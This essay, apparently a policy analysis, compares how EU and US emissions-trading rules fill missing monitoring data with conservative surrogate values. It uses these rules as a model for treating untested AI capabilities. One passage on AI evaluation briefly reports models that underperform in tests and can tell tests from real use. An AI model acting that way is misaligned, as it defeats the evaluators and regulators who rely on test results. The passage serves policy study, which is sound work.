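# Conservative Default Values for Missing Emissions Data as a Precedent for Untested AI Capabilities

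## What emissions trading and AI capability testing each measure

Emissions trading limits pollution by making companies hold a permit for every tonne they emit. A government fixes the total number of permits, called allowances, and lets companies buy and sell them. In the European Union's scheme, the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), one allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. The scheme depends on companies counting their own emissions correctly, but meters break, records go missing and laboratories lose samples. When a figure is missing, the rules require companies to enter a substitute that is more likely to overstate emissions than understate them.

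Companies that build the most advanced AI models test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the results determine which safeguards they add. Sometimes nobody runs the test, or the testers run it badly. When a result is missing or unreliable, should regulators assume that the model has the hazardous capability, much as European regulators assume that missing tonnes of emissions were released?

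### One year in the European carbon market

Before the reporting year starts, an operator, the company that runs an installation and must report its emissions, writes a monitoring plan. It sends the plan to the competent authority, the national regulator that approves these plans and checks the emissions reports that follow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which sets the monitoring rules for the whole system, requires the operator to attach evidence that its measurements are precise enough and an assessment of where its data could go wrong. The Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), a short guide for operators, compares the plan to a recipe, because another person following it should arrive at the same total.

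The required precision of measurements depends mostly on how much an installation emits. Installations that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must in principle meet the strictest standard for all but their most trivial fuels and materials. For fuel quantities, that can mean an uncertainty of at most ±1.5%. An operator that falls short must improve its equipment or show the authority that the improvement is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. To judge whether the cost is unreasonable, the authority values the gain in accuracy at €80 per allowance and compares that value with the cost.

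Monitoring then runs from 1 January to 31 December. Some operators measure the gas in the chimney directly, but for fossil fuels the usual method is to calculate it from what went into the furnace:

emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The net calorific value is the heat in a tonne of fuel, the emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of heat, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns. For example, at round figures of 25 gigajoules per tonne, 0.095 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule and complete combustion, a plant that burns 10,000 tonnes of coal emits 10,000 × 25 × 0.095 × 1 = 23,750 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Any of the four inputs can be missing, whether the fuel quantity, which comes from a meter or a weighbridge, or the other three, which come from laboratory analysis of samples or, where the plan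 allows a lower standard, from published figures.

After December, the operator submits an annual emissions report to a verifier, an outside firm that checks it. The operator chooses and hires the verifier from the firms that a national accreditation body has approved. The verifier studies the installation, works out where errors are most likely, checks the data in detail and usually visits the site. The operator must correct any misstatements the verifier finds, and the verified report is due by 31 March.

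According to the European Commission's page on the compliance cycle, the operator must surrender enough allowances by 30 September to cover the previous year's emissions. It may have received some for free and bought others at government auctions or from companies with allowances to spare. For each tonne not covered, the operator pays a penalty of €100, which rises with inflation, and the names of penalised companies are made public.

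### Allowances and offset credits

Carbon markets also trade offset credits. A project developer earns a credit by cutting or removing a tonne of emissions outside the cap, for example by capturing landfill methane that would otherwise escape. Some trading systems let companies use a limited number of credits in place of allowances, and other buyers use them to back voluntary climate pledges.

An allowance is a share of a fixed total, and its holder uses it up by emitting. A credit adds to that total, so the atmosphere ends up no worse only if the reduction really happened. No instrument can measure the reduction directly, because it depends on what the landfill would have emitted without the project. The project developer estimates that baseline and subtracts actual emissions, so a project with a baseline of 5,000 tonnes and actual emissions of 2,000 earns 3,000 credits. The incentive to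 misstate also differs, since an operator saves money by undercounting emissions and a developer makes money by overcounting reductions.

### What "conservative" means

Article 3 of the monitoring regulation defines assumptions as conservative when their purpose is "to ensure that no under-estimation of annual emissions occurs". An overestimate of any size satisfies this definition. However, Article 7 requires operators to make sure that their figures are "neither systematically nor knowingly inaccurate", and a deliberate overestimate is both. The European Commission resolves this tension by asking for accuracy first and turning to conservative figures mainly where a measurement is missing or would cost more than it is worth.

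For offset credits, a conservative estimate is a low one, because the risk is overstating the tonnes avoided. As with reported emissions, any error does not favour the party reporting.

Surrogate data is the figure put in place of a missing measurement, and a safety margin is the amount added to cover uncertainty. Suppose a household's water meter jams on 1 March and a plumber replaces it on 1 April. The water company has no reading for March but still has to send a bill. The family used 11 cubic metres in February and 13 in April, so the company starts from the average, 12. The family may have used more in March than in either of those months, so the company adds a safety margin of 2 and bills for 14, which is the surrogate data.

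Now suppose that the company instead has a published tariff that charges any home without a working meter for 18 cubic metres a month. That 18 is a default value, because the company fixed it in advance for every household, regardless of what this one used in February. Once it appears on the March bill, it is also surrogate data, since "surrogate data" refers to how a number is used and "default value" refers to where it came from. The figure may well include a safety margin, and a family that normally uses 12 has a good reason to get its meter repaired.

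When a required measurement is missing for a period or parameter, Article 66 requires the operator to fill the data gap with "conservative surrogate data", using a method it sets out in a written procedure.

### What an AI capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a specified, potentially hazardous task. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, covers tests for abilities that could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for advanced hacking, and for some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Testers may give a model hundreds of hard multiple-choice questions or a programming job in a simulated office. They may also use a red team, a group that plays the attacker and looks for ways to get dangerous help from the model.

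A plain question rarely shows everything a model can do. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and computing power to bring out the rest. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes several techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Such techniques can raise performance by as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power would. A score therefore depends on the testers' effort as well as on the model. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model can do when better elicited.

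Test errors therefore tend to understate what a model can do. A low score means little unless we know how hard the testers tried, whereas a model that completes a realistic hazardous task has shown that it can. Tests can also overstate capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that models can pick the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut, which inflates the score. It also describes models that perform worse in tests than in other settings, and models that can tell a test from real use. As a result, testing before release has become less reliable.

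Companies attach consequences to test results through capability thresholds, which are levels of hazardous capability at which a law or company policy requires added safeguards. The thresholds usually take the form of if-then commitments. For example, if tests find that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, then the developer tightens security around the model, restricts who can use it and monitors conversations in real time. The required steps become more drastic as capability rises. In the policies that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, OpenAI committed to add safeguards at a level it calls "High" and to halt further development at "Critical" until its protections met a stricter standard. Meta committed not to release a model that reached its own "High" level. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. Most of these commitments were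 voluntary, although the EU and California had begun to write parts of the practice into law.

AI developers mostly test their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A few had earlier or deeper access, including British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. According to the paper, self-testing falls short partly because a company cannot foresee every misuse of its product, and partly because the people who judge whether a model is safe work for a firm that loses money when a launch is delayed. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI models, so they have a stake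 in the rigorous outside auditing they propose, but the conflict of interest they describe is hard to dispute.

AI developers test their own models, and European power companies likewise measure their own emissions and pay their own verifiers. But a power company needs the regulator's approval for its method, must give the verifier access to its records, and cannot miss the deadline unnoticed. Outside testing of AI models had few comparable requirements when Brundage and colleagues reviewed it. Companies took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts, and often updated a model afterwards without having outsiders retest it.

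Emissions are measured in tonnes, which can be added up, so a cautious regulator can make an emissions figure slightly higher. A capability threshold requires a yes-or-no judgement, and most company policies set no explicit numerical limit on acceptable risk. This makes it much harder to apply a similarly small adjustment to an untested capability.

### Why a blank cannot stay blank

If the coal plant above lost its fuel records for one month and added up only the other eleven, its reported total would fall by about 1,980 tonnes. At €80 an allowance, the operator would save roughly €158,000 and avoid the penalty, because it would have surrendered an allowance for every reported tonne. If missing data always counted as zero, operators would gain from broken meters. Article 66 prevents a single missing figure from being counted as zero. Article 70 covers missing reports by requiring the competent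 authority to make a conservative estimate of the installation's emissions if no verified report arrives by the deadline.

A missing AI test has a similar effect for a different reason. An if-then commitment requires safeguards only once someone finds the capability, so the safeguards stay off if nobody has looked, or looked hard. A model that showed no dangerous capability in months of skilled testing can end up under the same rules as a model nobody examined. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating this lack of evidence as evidence of safety, noting that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

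The obvious repair is a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats something as true until the affected party proves otherwise. Regulators would treat an untested model as having the capability, and the developer could overturn the presumption by running a proper test, just as the family can escape the 18 cubic metres by mending its meter. Whether this is wise depends heavily on the consequences of mistakes. If emissions are overestimated, the operator must surrender extra allowances in proportion to the size of the gap. Wrongly presuming that a model has a dangerous capability could keep a harmless model from being released or burden its users with restrictions that protect nobody, while wrongly presuming that it lacks one could give anyone with an account real help with a weapon. Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who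 act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

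## How EU rules fill gaps in an installation's emissions data

When a meter breaks, EU rules require the operator to estimate the missing data from the best surviving evidence and, in most cases, to add a margin that makes an underestimate unlikely. They rarely require a worst-case assumption. The national authority makes its own estimate only when the operator's report is late, unverified or defective.

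Article 66 of the monitoring regulation requires operators to use conservative surrogate data only for missing data. Under the current text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 66 Treatment of data gaps for emissions reporting*, the operator estimates the missing parameter for the period in question and keeps everything else as measured. If a laboratory loses one month's analyses of a plant's coal, the operator estimates the emission factor for that month but keeps the month's coal weights and all data for the other eleven months.

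If the operator foresaw this kind of failure, the monitoring plan that the authority approved already contains a written procedure for the estimate. Otherwise, the operator must write one and ask the authority to approve a change to the plan. Approval in advance prevents the operator from choosing, after the failure, whichever method gives the lowest total.

The annual emissions report must also disclose each gap. According to *Data Gaps and Non-Conformities* (2013), a working paper from the Compliance Forum of national authorities, the operator must state which fuel or emission source the gap affects, why it arose, the date and time it began and ended, and the emissions calculated from surrogate data. If the monitoring plan does not yet contain the estimation method, the operator must describe it in detail and give evidence that it does not underestimate emissions. Readers of the report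 can then tell which tonnes are based on measurements and which on estimates.

This working paper and the European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013) give the formulas for surrogate data, which Article 66 does not contain. Both documents are advisory and date from the time of an earlier law, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 601/2012* (2012). The rule on missing data was Article 65 in that law, with almost the same wording as today's Article 66. The duty to submit a verified report has since moved from Article 67 to Article 68, but Article 70 still covers the authority's own estimate.

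### Six ways to replace a missing number

Some bad data needs only a correction. If a scale turns out to have drifted by 2%, the operator can adjust the earlier readings, because it knows the size of the error and the scale still responded to changes in weight. If nobody can work out the error, the operator must reject the readings, which creates a gap. A badly run AI test raises the same choice between adjusting the score and throwing it out. Gaps also arise when a conveyor-belt scale stops while the plant keeps running, when laboratory samples turn out to be contaminated, or when someone loses the paper delivery notes before copying them.

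Companies outside emissions trading often leave such gaps unfilled because filling them would cost too much. An operator that owes an allowance for every tonne it emits must fill them, and it has a motive to choose a low estimate. The Compliance Forum therefore ranked the estimates that engineers already use and added a safety margin to most of them. It calls the ranks "tracks", and an operator should normally use the highest track that its evidence allows.

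| Track | What the operator still has | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A second source as good as the one that failed | S |
| 2 | A second source of lower quality | S + S × (Us − Ut), or S + S × x% |
| 3 | A published default value | S + UL, or S + S × x% |
| 4 | Another quantity that moves with the missing one | S + 2σ, or S + S × x% |
| 5 | Past records of the same quantity | S + 2σ, the highest past value, or S + S × x% |
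| 6 | None of the above | An estimate that includes expert opinion, with a margin for the individual case |

S is the surrogate value before any margin. Us is the uncertainty of the second source, Ut is the uncertainty the approved monitoring plan allows, and UL is the uncertainty published with a default value. σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values scatter around their average. x% is a margin the operator proposes and must justify.

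If a plant weighs its coal on two certified scales and one breaks, it still has a certified measurement, so under track 1 it reports the other scale's figure with no margin. The coal supplier's laboratory results can serve equally well if an accredited laboratory produced them under the sampling rules that bind the operator.

Track 2 covers a spare instrument that is less precise. Take the coal plant from the first section, which burns about 833 tonnes of coal a month, and suppose that its plan commits it to an uncertainty of 2.5%. Its main scale fails for a month, and a spare scale with an uncertainty of 6% records 833 tonnes. The plant reports

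833 + 833 × (0.06 − 0.025) = 862 tonnes of coal.

The extra 29 tonnes of coal correspond to about 69 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would cost about €5,500 at €80 an allowance. The formula adds only the difference between the two uncertainties because the authority already accepts an uncertainty of 2.5% in an ordinary month.

For laboratory values such as the emission factor, the operator compares the second source with the one that failed, because the regulation sets no permitted uncertainty to subtract. If the operator's own laboratory has taken part in a round robin, a trial in which several laboratories analyse the same sample, the operator takes the margin from the trial's result.

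Track 3, using a published default value, works only for laboratory values, because published tables don't include how much coal a particular plant burned in a given month. The operator can take the default from the regulation itself, national authorities, scientific literature or the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The operator should first show that the default is a good estimate, which is easiest for a standard commodity that varies little. It then adds the published uncertainty, unless the publisher has already included it in the figure. For example, a default emission factor of 0.095 with an uncertainty of 0.005 would become 0.100. The EU's border levy on the emissions behind imported goods also uses published default values, but for a different purpose.

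Under track 4, the operator estimates the missing quantity from something it did measure, such as a power station's fuel use from its electricity output, or a heating plant's from the weather. The operator compares the calculation with meter readings from a period when both were available, and finds the standard deviation of the differences. It then adds twice that figure to the estimate, so if the calculation gives 800 tonnes of coal and the standard deviation is 20 tonnes, it reports 840. The Compliance Forum warns that a close statistical fit does not guarantee a proper estimate, and asks the operator to examine why the two quantities move together. For example, a formula that fitted well for years can fail when the plant changes its boiler.

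Track 5 relies on the plant's own history. For laboratory values the Compliance Forum proposes at least 20 samples, ten from before the gap and ten from after it, all representative of conditions during the gap and all from the same fuel supplier. The operator takes their average and adds two standard deviations. If the 20 samples average 0.0950 with a standard deviation of 0.0010, it reports 0.0970, and that month's emissions rise by about 2%. (In the running text the Compliance Forum speaks of adding one standard deviation, but its formula adds two, and the European Commission's summary repeats the formula.)

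With fewer than 20 samples, the operator uses the highest value on record and adds no margin. This often gives a lower figure than the formula would. If the values follow a bell curve, the highest of ten samples is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of five only about 1.2. A shorter record therefore tends to lead to a smaller margin above the mean, when a conservative rule should produce a larger one. The Compliance Forum switches to a justified x% when the record is too thin to give a sensible standard deviation, but it sets no minimum number of samples for using the highest value.

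A higher-ranked method can also carry a larger margin than one ranked below it. In the examples above, the published default ranks above the plant's own history, yet it adds 5% while the history adds 2%. The order follows the regulation's existing grades of monitoring method, which accept published values, though as a less precise method. The European Commission says the hierarchy matches those grades as far as possible and otherwise aims for the best available data.

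Track 6 covers the remaining cases. The Compliance Forum's example is an unplanned shutdown in which an operator burns off varying amounts of gas in a flare with no working meter. Records from an earlier shutdown may help, but conditions will have differed, so the operator combines them with other process data and an expert's judgement. The expert has to justify why emissions should not be expected to exceed the estimate. No formula applies, and neither the Compliance Forum nor the European Commission recommends a size for the margin.

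The x% margin deserves some suspicion because the operator proposes its size and also has to pay for it. The margin appears in tracks 2 to 5 wherever nobody can quantify the uncertainty, and the Compliance Forum gives no figure for it. The Forum advises only that the margin can be smaller when a second instrument measured the same thing, and should be larger when the estimate comes from published values, correlations or historical data. The verifier and the authority have to notice if the operator's proposal is too low.

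Sometimes the conservative choice is to subtract a margin from an estimate rather than add one. Some plants calculate emissions by adding up the carbon that enters the site and subtracting the carbon that leaves in products. If a steelworks loses its record of the carbon in the steel it sold, a high estimate of that carbon would reduce its reported emissions.

### Continuous monitors and airlines

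Installations that measure the gas in their chimneys directly do not use the tracks. There were 274 of them in 2024, or 3.2% of installations, according to the European Commission's *Functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), its annual report on the system. Under Article 45 of the European Commission's monitoring regulation, these operators replace each missing hour of a concentration reading with

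average concentration + 2σ,

where the average and the standard deviation normally come from the reporting year. If the plant has changed so much that the year is unrepresentative, the operator agrees on another period with the authority. A monitor that takes a reading every hour leaves thousands of values behind, so the regulation can prescribe one formula and spare everyone the argument about which evidence to use.

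Suppose a chimney emits 100,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, with an average of 200 grams of carbon dioxide per cubic metre and a standard deviation of 10 grams. A normal hour yields 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For a missing hour, the operator enters 22 tonnes, based on a concentration two standard deviations above the average. A 48-hour monitoring failure therefore adds 96 tonnes to reported emissions, worth about €7,700 in allowances.

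That margin is generous if the gas fluctuates randomly from hour to hour, because high and low hours largely cancel out. The true total for the 48 hours would very probably lie within about 14 tonnes of the average-based figure. But neighbouring hours usually resemble one another, and a plant running badly at noon may still be running badly at midnight. Adding two standard deviations to every hour protects against underestimating emissions that were unusually high throughout the gap.

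The formula is less reliable when the gas's composition caused the reading to be missing. Article 45 also applies when a monitor is "out of range", which can mean that the concentration rose above the highest value the instrument can record. The true figure may well then exceed the average plus two standard deviations. The Compliance Forum guards against this problem by requiring that past records represent conditions during the gap, but Article 45 contains no equivalent check for concentrations.

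For other quantities, such as gas flow, the operator calculates a substitute from a mass or energy balance, using what went into the process to work out what must have left it. The operator then checks the method against the remaining measurements and against normal operation over a period as long as the gap. Article 45 specifies no margin for these substitutes.

The EU margin for a missing concentration stays the same as missing hours accumulate, whereas the US rules for power plants raise the substitute value. The EU instead requires operators to promptly inform the authority and propose improvements if a measuring instrument is out of operation for more than five consecutive days in a calendar year.

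Similar rules apply to airlines. An aircraft operator with missing data for a flight uses the alternative method in its monitoring plan or, if that fails, estimates fuel consumption with a tool that the regulation permits. If more than 5% of the flights it reports in a year have missing data, it must inform the authority without undue delay and improve its monitoring. Each flight counts equally towards the 5%, whatever its length. Better Regulation's text of Article 66 uses the word "conservative" only for installations.

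### How sure the operator has to be

Taken literally, the regulation's definition of "conservative" cannot be met, because nobody can rule out that the true figure was higher than the estimate. The European Commission acknowledges that the definition is open to interpretation and reads it as calling for estimates that are at least as high as the true amount 95% of the time.

Measured data do not have to meet that standard. A well-calibrated meter errs in both directions, so a year of measurements understates emissions about half the time. The regulation allows this because the errors roughly cancel across thousands of installations. Errors in estimates cannot be presumed to cancel, because whoever makes an estimate can choose the method and has a financial interest in the result.

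The European Commission considered and rejected a fixed margin, such as 5% on top of every surrogate value, as a way to meet the 95% standard. It did so partly because no legislation provides such a figure and partly because no single figure would be conservative in every case. In the Commission's example, one quantity follows a steady trend from roughly 0.250 to 0.256 over the year, so a 2% margin nearly covers its whole movement and may be excessive. Another varies with the seasons between roughly 0.054 and 0.059, a range of about 9%, so the same margin may be just right or too little.

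The European Commission recommends asking people for a limit instead of a percentage, because an authority and an operator often find a limit easier to agree on. In its example, they expect the missing value of the seasonal quantity to be 0.0585 and consider a value above 0.0595 extremely unlikely.

1. The European Commission interprets "extremely unlikely" as the edge of a 99% confidence interval, so the true value has a 99% chance of lying within 0.001 of 0.0585.
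2. On a bell curve, a 99% interval extends 2.58 standard deviations to each side. One standard deviation is therefore 0.001 / 2.58 = 0.00039.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, so the margin is 0.001 × 1.96 / 2.58 = 0.00076.

The surrogate value is

0.0585 + 0.001 × 1.96 / 2.58 = 0.05926.

This is stricter than the European Commission's own reading of "conservative". A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of cases at each end, but only those at the upper end are underestimated, so the figure of 0.05926 is high enough 97.5% of the time. For a figure that is high enough exactly 95% of the time, the operator would need to add only 1.645 standard deviations, which gives 0.05914. Adding two standard deviations, as the Compliance Forum does, makes the figure high enough nearly 98% of the time.

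The margin in this example is only 1.3% of the expected value, so a flat 2% would have been ample, even though the example was meant to show the limits of a flat margin. The example still supports a tailored margin, since the 1.3% comes from what the two sides knew about this particular gap. The 1.3% also depends on how they understood "extremely unlikely". If they had taken it to mean the edge of a 95% interval, the answer would have been 0.0595. In emissions reporting, the difference between the two readings would add about 0.4% to one of the operator's inputs for a limited period.

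### What the verifier checks

The verifier examines the operator's choice of method before the report reaches the authority. *Article 18 Verification of methods applied for missing data*, in the European Commission's Regulation 2018/2067 on verification, sets out the verifier's duties. In the text adopted in 2018, which the Commission has since amended, these duties depend on how far the operator has got in obtaining approval for the method.

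If the operator used a method from its approved monitoring plan, the verifier checks that the method suited the situation and was applied correctly. If the authority approved a new method, the verifier checks its application and documentation. If the operator could not obtain approval in time, the verifier must judge whether the approach avoids underestimating emissions and whether it causes material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to affect the verifier's verdict on the report. An operator can therefore file its report on time while an approval is pending, but without the protection of an agreed method.

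The verifier must also check whether the operator's controls effectively prevent missing data, so it may question repeated meter failures even at a plant that fills every gap according to the rules.

Article 18 sets a different test for the data that installations submit to claim free allowances. A company can get more free allowances by overstating its past activity. The verifier has to check that substitute data are neither underestimated nor overestimated. An operator with a broken meter may therefore have to use a high estimate in its emissions report and an unbiased one in its application for allowances.

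### When the authority makes the estimate

The version of Article 70 in force since 1 January 2025, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 70 Determination of emissions by the competent authority* (2025), requires the authority to make a conservative estimate if a report is missing, if a verified report does not comply with the monitoring regulation, or if nobody verified the report according to the rules. The duty now also covers aircraft's non-CO2 warming effects. If the verifier found smaller errors that the operator left uncorrected, the authority assesses them, makes an estimate where appropriate and tells the operator which corrections to make.

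The authority adds a margin to cover uncertainty in the data, so a conservative estimate does not always need one. In the European Commission's experience, reports are most often missing because the operator forgot to send them or verification ran late. In these cases the monitoring data are complete, and the authority can use them without any addition.

A bankrupt company is a harder case because it may not have paid a verifier, and it may have run the plant for only part of the year, at low output or not at all. Using the previous year's emissions would be conservative but could greatly overstate the total. The European Commission advises the authority to use the latest approved monitoring plan to identify what data are missing before it estimates anything. The authority then asks the operator for any surviving evidence, such as readings from substitute meters or leftover fuel samples that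 a laboratory could still analyse. It assesses the risks and decides whether to visit the site before choosing a method and a margin. Usually the problem affects one fuel or one laboratory value, and the authority can accept the rest of the report.

An installation that should have joined the system but never did has no monitoring plan, so the European Commission treats its entire data flow as one gap. This is the closest European equivalent of an untested AI model, yet even here the authority does not go straight to a worst case. The Commission points out that the plant may still have data, such as fuel invoices or production records, that would let the authority estimate its emissions. It is less clear what the equivalent records would be for an AI model.

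Authorities seldom have to make these estimates. For 2024, the European Commission reported that authorities in 12 countries had estimated the emissions of 62 installations. Some installations needed estimates for several years, so there were 87 estimates in total, 33 for 2024 and 54 for earlier years. The Commission puts the 62 at about 0.55% of all installations, but its companion document, *Technical information* (2025), counts 8,704 installations, which would make the share 0.7%. Estimates were proportionally more common in aviation, where three countries made them for 17 aircraft operators, down from 22 a year earlier, in a system with 393 operators. The report for 2025 came out on 9 November 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025* (2026), so newer counts may differ.

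The low numbers fit the general record of compliance, since operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions from power, industry and aviation met their obligations on time in the 2024 cycle. They also depend on how closely authorities check the reports. Fourteen authorities, including Northern Ireland's, analysed every installation's report in detail, while Germany analysed 27% of them, Belgium 10% and Sweden 5%. Authorities rejected 37 verified reports from installations, 30 of them in France. French operators seem unlikely to be so much worse at reporting than everyone else, so differences in national practice probably explain part of the gap.

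These counts also leave out the gaps that operators fill themselves under Article 66. Each operator discloses its surrogate data to its authority, but the Commission's two documents don't give EU totals for the number of gaps or the tonnes involved. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the reported emissions is estimated, or whether the margins have been large enough.

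## How the US power-plant rules make substitute values stricter as gaps grow

American power plants attach a code to every hourly emissions figure they report, showing whether a monitor measured it or a formula supplied it. This lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) count the estimated hours across the whole industry. A European operator proposes a method and often a margin, but an American plant has little choice. Its software automatically calculates the surrogate value ("substitute data" in US rules), which rises as the monitor's record gets worse.

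Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants. It works like the EU ETS, but each allowance covers one US ton (907 kilograms) of the gas. The EPA published the monitoring rules in January 1993 as Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Later trading programmes for nitrogen oxides and a carbon market run by north-eastern states also adopted these rules.

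According to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), a plant must report emissions for every hour it runs. If its main monitor fails, it can use a certified backup monitor or take readings with an EPA-approved test method. Many plants have no backup, and the test methods are slow and expensive, so plants fill most gaps with a surrogate value, which the EPA intends to be "conservatively high". *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, by EPA officials Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, lists the complete data record among the fundamentals of the agency's trading programmes, along with incentives and automatic penalties.

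### Monitor data availability

How harsh the surrogate value is depends mainly on monitor data availability, the percentage of a plant's operating hours for which its monitor gave valid data:

monitor data availability = valid monitored hours / operating hours × 100

The plant counts both numbers over its last 8,760 operating hours, which equals a year of non-stop running. Hours when the plant was off don't count. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* also excludes hours more than three years old, so a plant that ran for only 6,000 hours in three years divides by 6,000.

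Plants must check their monitors every day against gas of known concentration, every quarter at three concentrations, and once or twice a year against an independent measuring method. If a plant misses a test deadline, the readings after that deadline are invalid, even if the monitor was working accurately.

The software recalculates availability every hour, including during a gap. With 8,760 hours in the record, availability is exactly 95% when 438 hours are missing, 90% when 876 are missing and 80% when 1,752 are missing. If a plant with a perfect record lost its monitor and kept running, it would fall below 95% after about 18 days, below 90% after 37 and below 80% after 73. Repairing the monitor would not restore the record at once, because the missing hours would keep counting until the plant had run for another 8,760. (A regulator could calculate a similar ratio for AI, of tests properly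 completed to tests required.)

### The sulphur dioxide ladder

After a monitor has recorded 720 valid hours of sulphur dioxide data, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets the substitute value for each missing hour.

| Monitor data availability | Shorter gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 24 hours: that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
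| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 8 hours: that average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 80% to below 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | Same |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Same |

Hourly readings were at or below the 90th percentile in nine hours out of ten. The maximum potential concentration is an upper limit for the unit and its fuel. For natural gas, the plant can calculate it from the highest sulphur content and lowest heat content found in samples.

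Suppose a coal plant's monitor fails for 30 hours. It read 400 parts per million (ppm) of sulphur dioxide in the hour before the gap and 440 in the hour after, an average of 420. Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 480 ppm, the 95th percentile was 520 and the highest reading was 600. The plant's maximum potential concentration is 1,000 ppm. Gas flows up the chimney at a steady rate, so every 200 ppm corresponds to one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour.

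| Monitor data availability | Value for each missing hour | Tons reported for 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 480 ppm | 72 |
| 90% to below 95% | 520 ppm | 78 |
| 80% to below 90% | 600 ppm | 90 |
| Below 80% | 1,000 ppm | 150 |

If the average of 420 ppm was about right, the plant emitted 63 tons, so the substitute values overstate its emissions by 14% at the least strict tier and by 138% at the strictest.

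The length of the gap also matters, because once a gap passes 24 hours the higher value applies to all of it. At 95% availability or more, a 24-hour gap would add 50.4 tons to the plant's total and a 25-hour gap would add 60. The twenty-fifth hour would therefore add 9.6 tons, while the plant emits about two in a normal hour, so the plant has a good reason to fix the monitor within a day.

A plant can also move into a stricter band during a gap. Suppose 420 hours were already missing from its record when the monitor failed. The first 18 hours of the failure bring the missing total to 438, which leaves data for exactly 95% of the year, and the other 12 fall in the next band. The plant reports 18 hours at 480 ppm and 12 at 520 ppm, or 74.4 tons.

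Whether these rules are stricter than the EU's depends on the monitor's record. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile lies about 1.3 standard deviations above the average and the 95th about 1.6, so the EU's fixed margin of two standard deviations for missing concentrations is stricter for a plant with a reliable monitor. The highest of 720 independent readings would typically lie about three standard deviations above the average, so the US rules are usually stricter for plants with unreliable monitors.

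The substitute values in the first three bands depend on the plant's own readings, so they estimate missing emissions better than a flat surcharge would, but they penalize plants unevenly. A plant with very steady emissions faces little penalty until its availability drops below 80%. If its last 720 readings had all fallen between 400 and 440 ppm, it could let its availability fall to 81% and still report no more than 440 ppm, about 5% above the average.

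For nitrogen oxides and gas flow, the plant looks back over 2,160 valid hours instead of 720. It also sorts those hours into ten bands by how hard the unit was running and compares each missing hour only with hours in the same band. For oxygen, the substitute values get lower as gaps grow, because less oxygen in the chimney implies that the plant burned more fuel. Since 2002, a plant that burns more than one fuel has also been allowed to compare a gap only with hours when it burned the same fuel.

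### A monitor with no history

A new monitor has no past readings from which to calculate a percentile. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial missing data procedures*, a plant with no valid sulphur dioxide data at all must report the maximum potential concentration for every missing hour. The requirement starts when the monitor passes its certification tests or when the deadline for those tests expires, whichever comes first, so a plant cannot avoid it by delaying the tests.

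The rules become much milder once the monitor has recorded some valid data. Until the monitor has 720 valid hours, the plant fills every gap, however long, with the average of the hour before and the hour after. Under this method, the 30-hour failure above would add only 63 tons. The EPA describes these early formulas as simple and likely to give values close to the true ones. A plant can use them only while its record builds up, and for three years at most.

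This is the nearest the power-plant rules come to the problem of an untested AI model. When a plant has no valid measurement, the regulator assumes the highest emissions its equipment could produce, and the plant can replace that assumption by measuring. The worst case for a boiler comes from the chemistry of its fuel, but an AI model has no equally obvious ceiling. The quick switch to a mild rule would also be risky for AI, because one weak capability test may reveal very little about what better elicitation would find, whereas one valid hour of monitoring is a good guide to the next hour at the same plant.

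For nitrogen oxides and gas flow, the rules have another fallback before the maximum value. If a new monitor has no data for the level at which the unit was running, the plant uses the average from the next higher level that has data, which is a comparable but more demanding case.

Replacing a monitor could also leave a plant without valid data for weeks, since it must certify the new equipment. To avoid this, the EPA lets the plant treat the new monitor's readings as provisionally valid after a first calibration. The plant then has 168 operating hours to check the monitor at three concentrations and 720 to compare it with an independent method. If the monitor passes everything on time, the readings count from the first calibration onwards. If it fails a major test, the plant must replace all the provisional readings with surrogate values. A similar rule for AI would let a developer release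 an updated model and provisionally rely on the old test results, on the condition that it retests promptly.

### When a plant can prove that its controls worked

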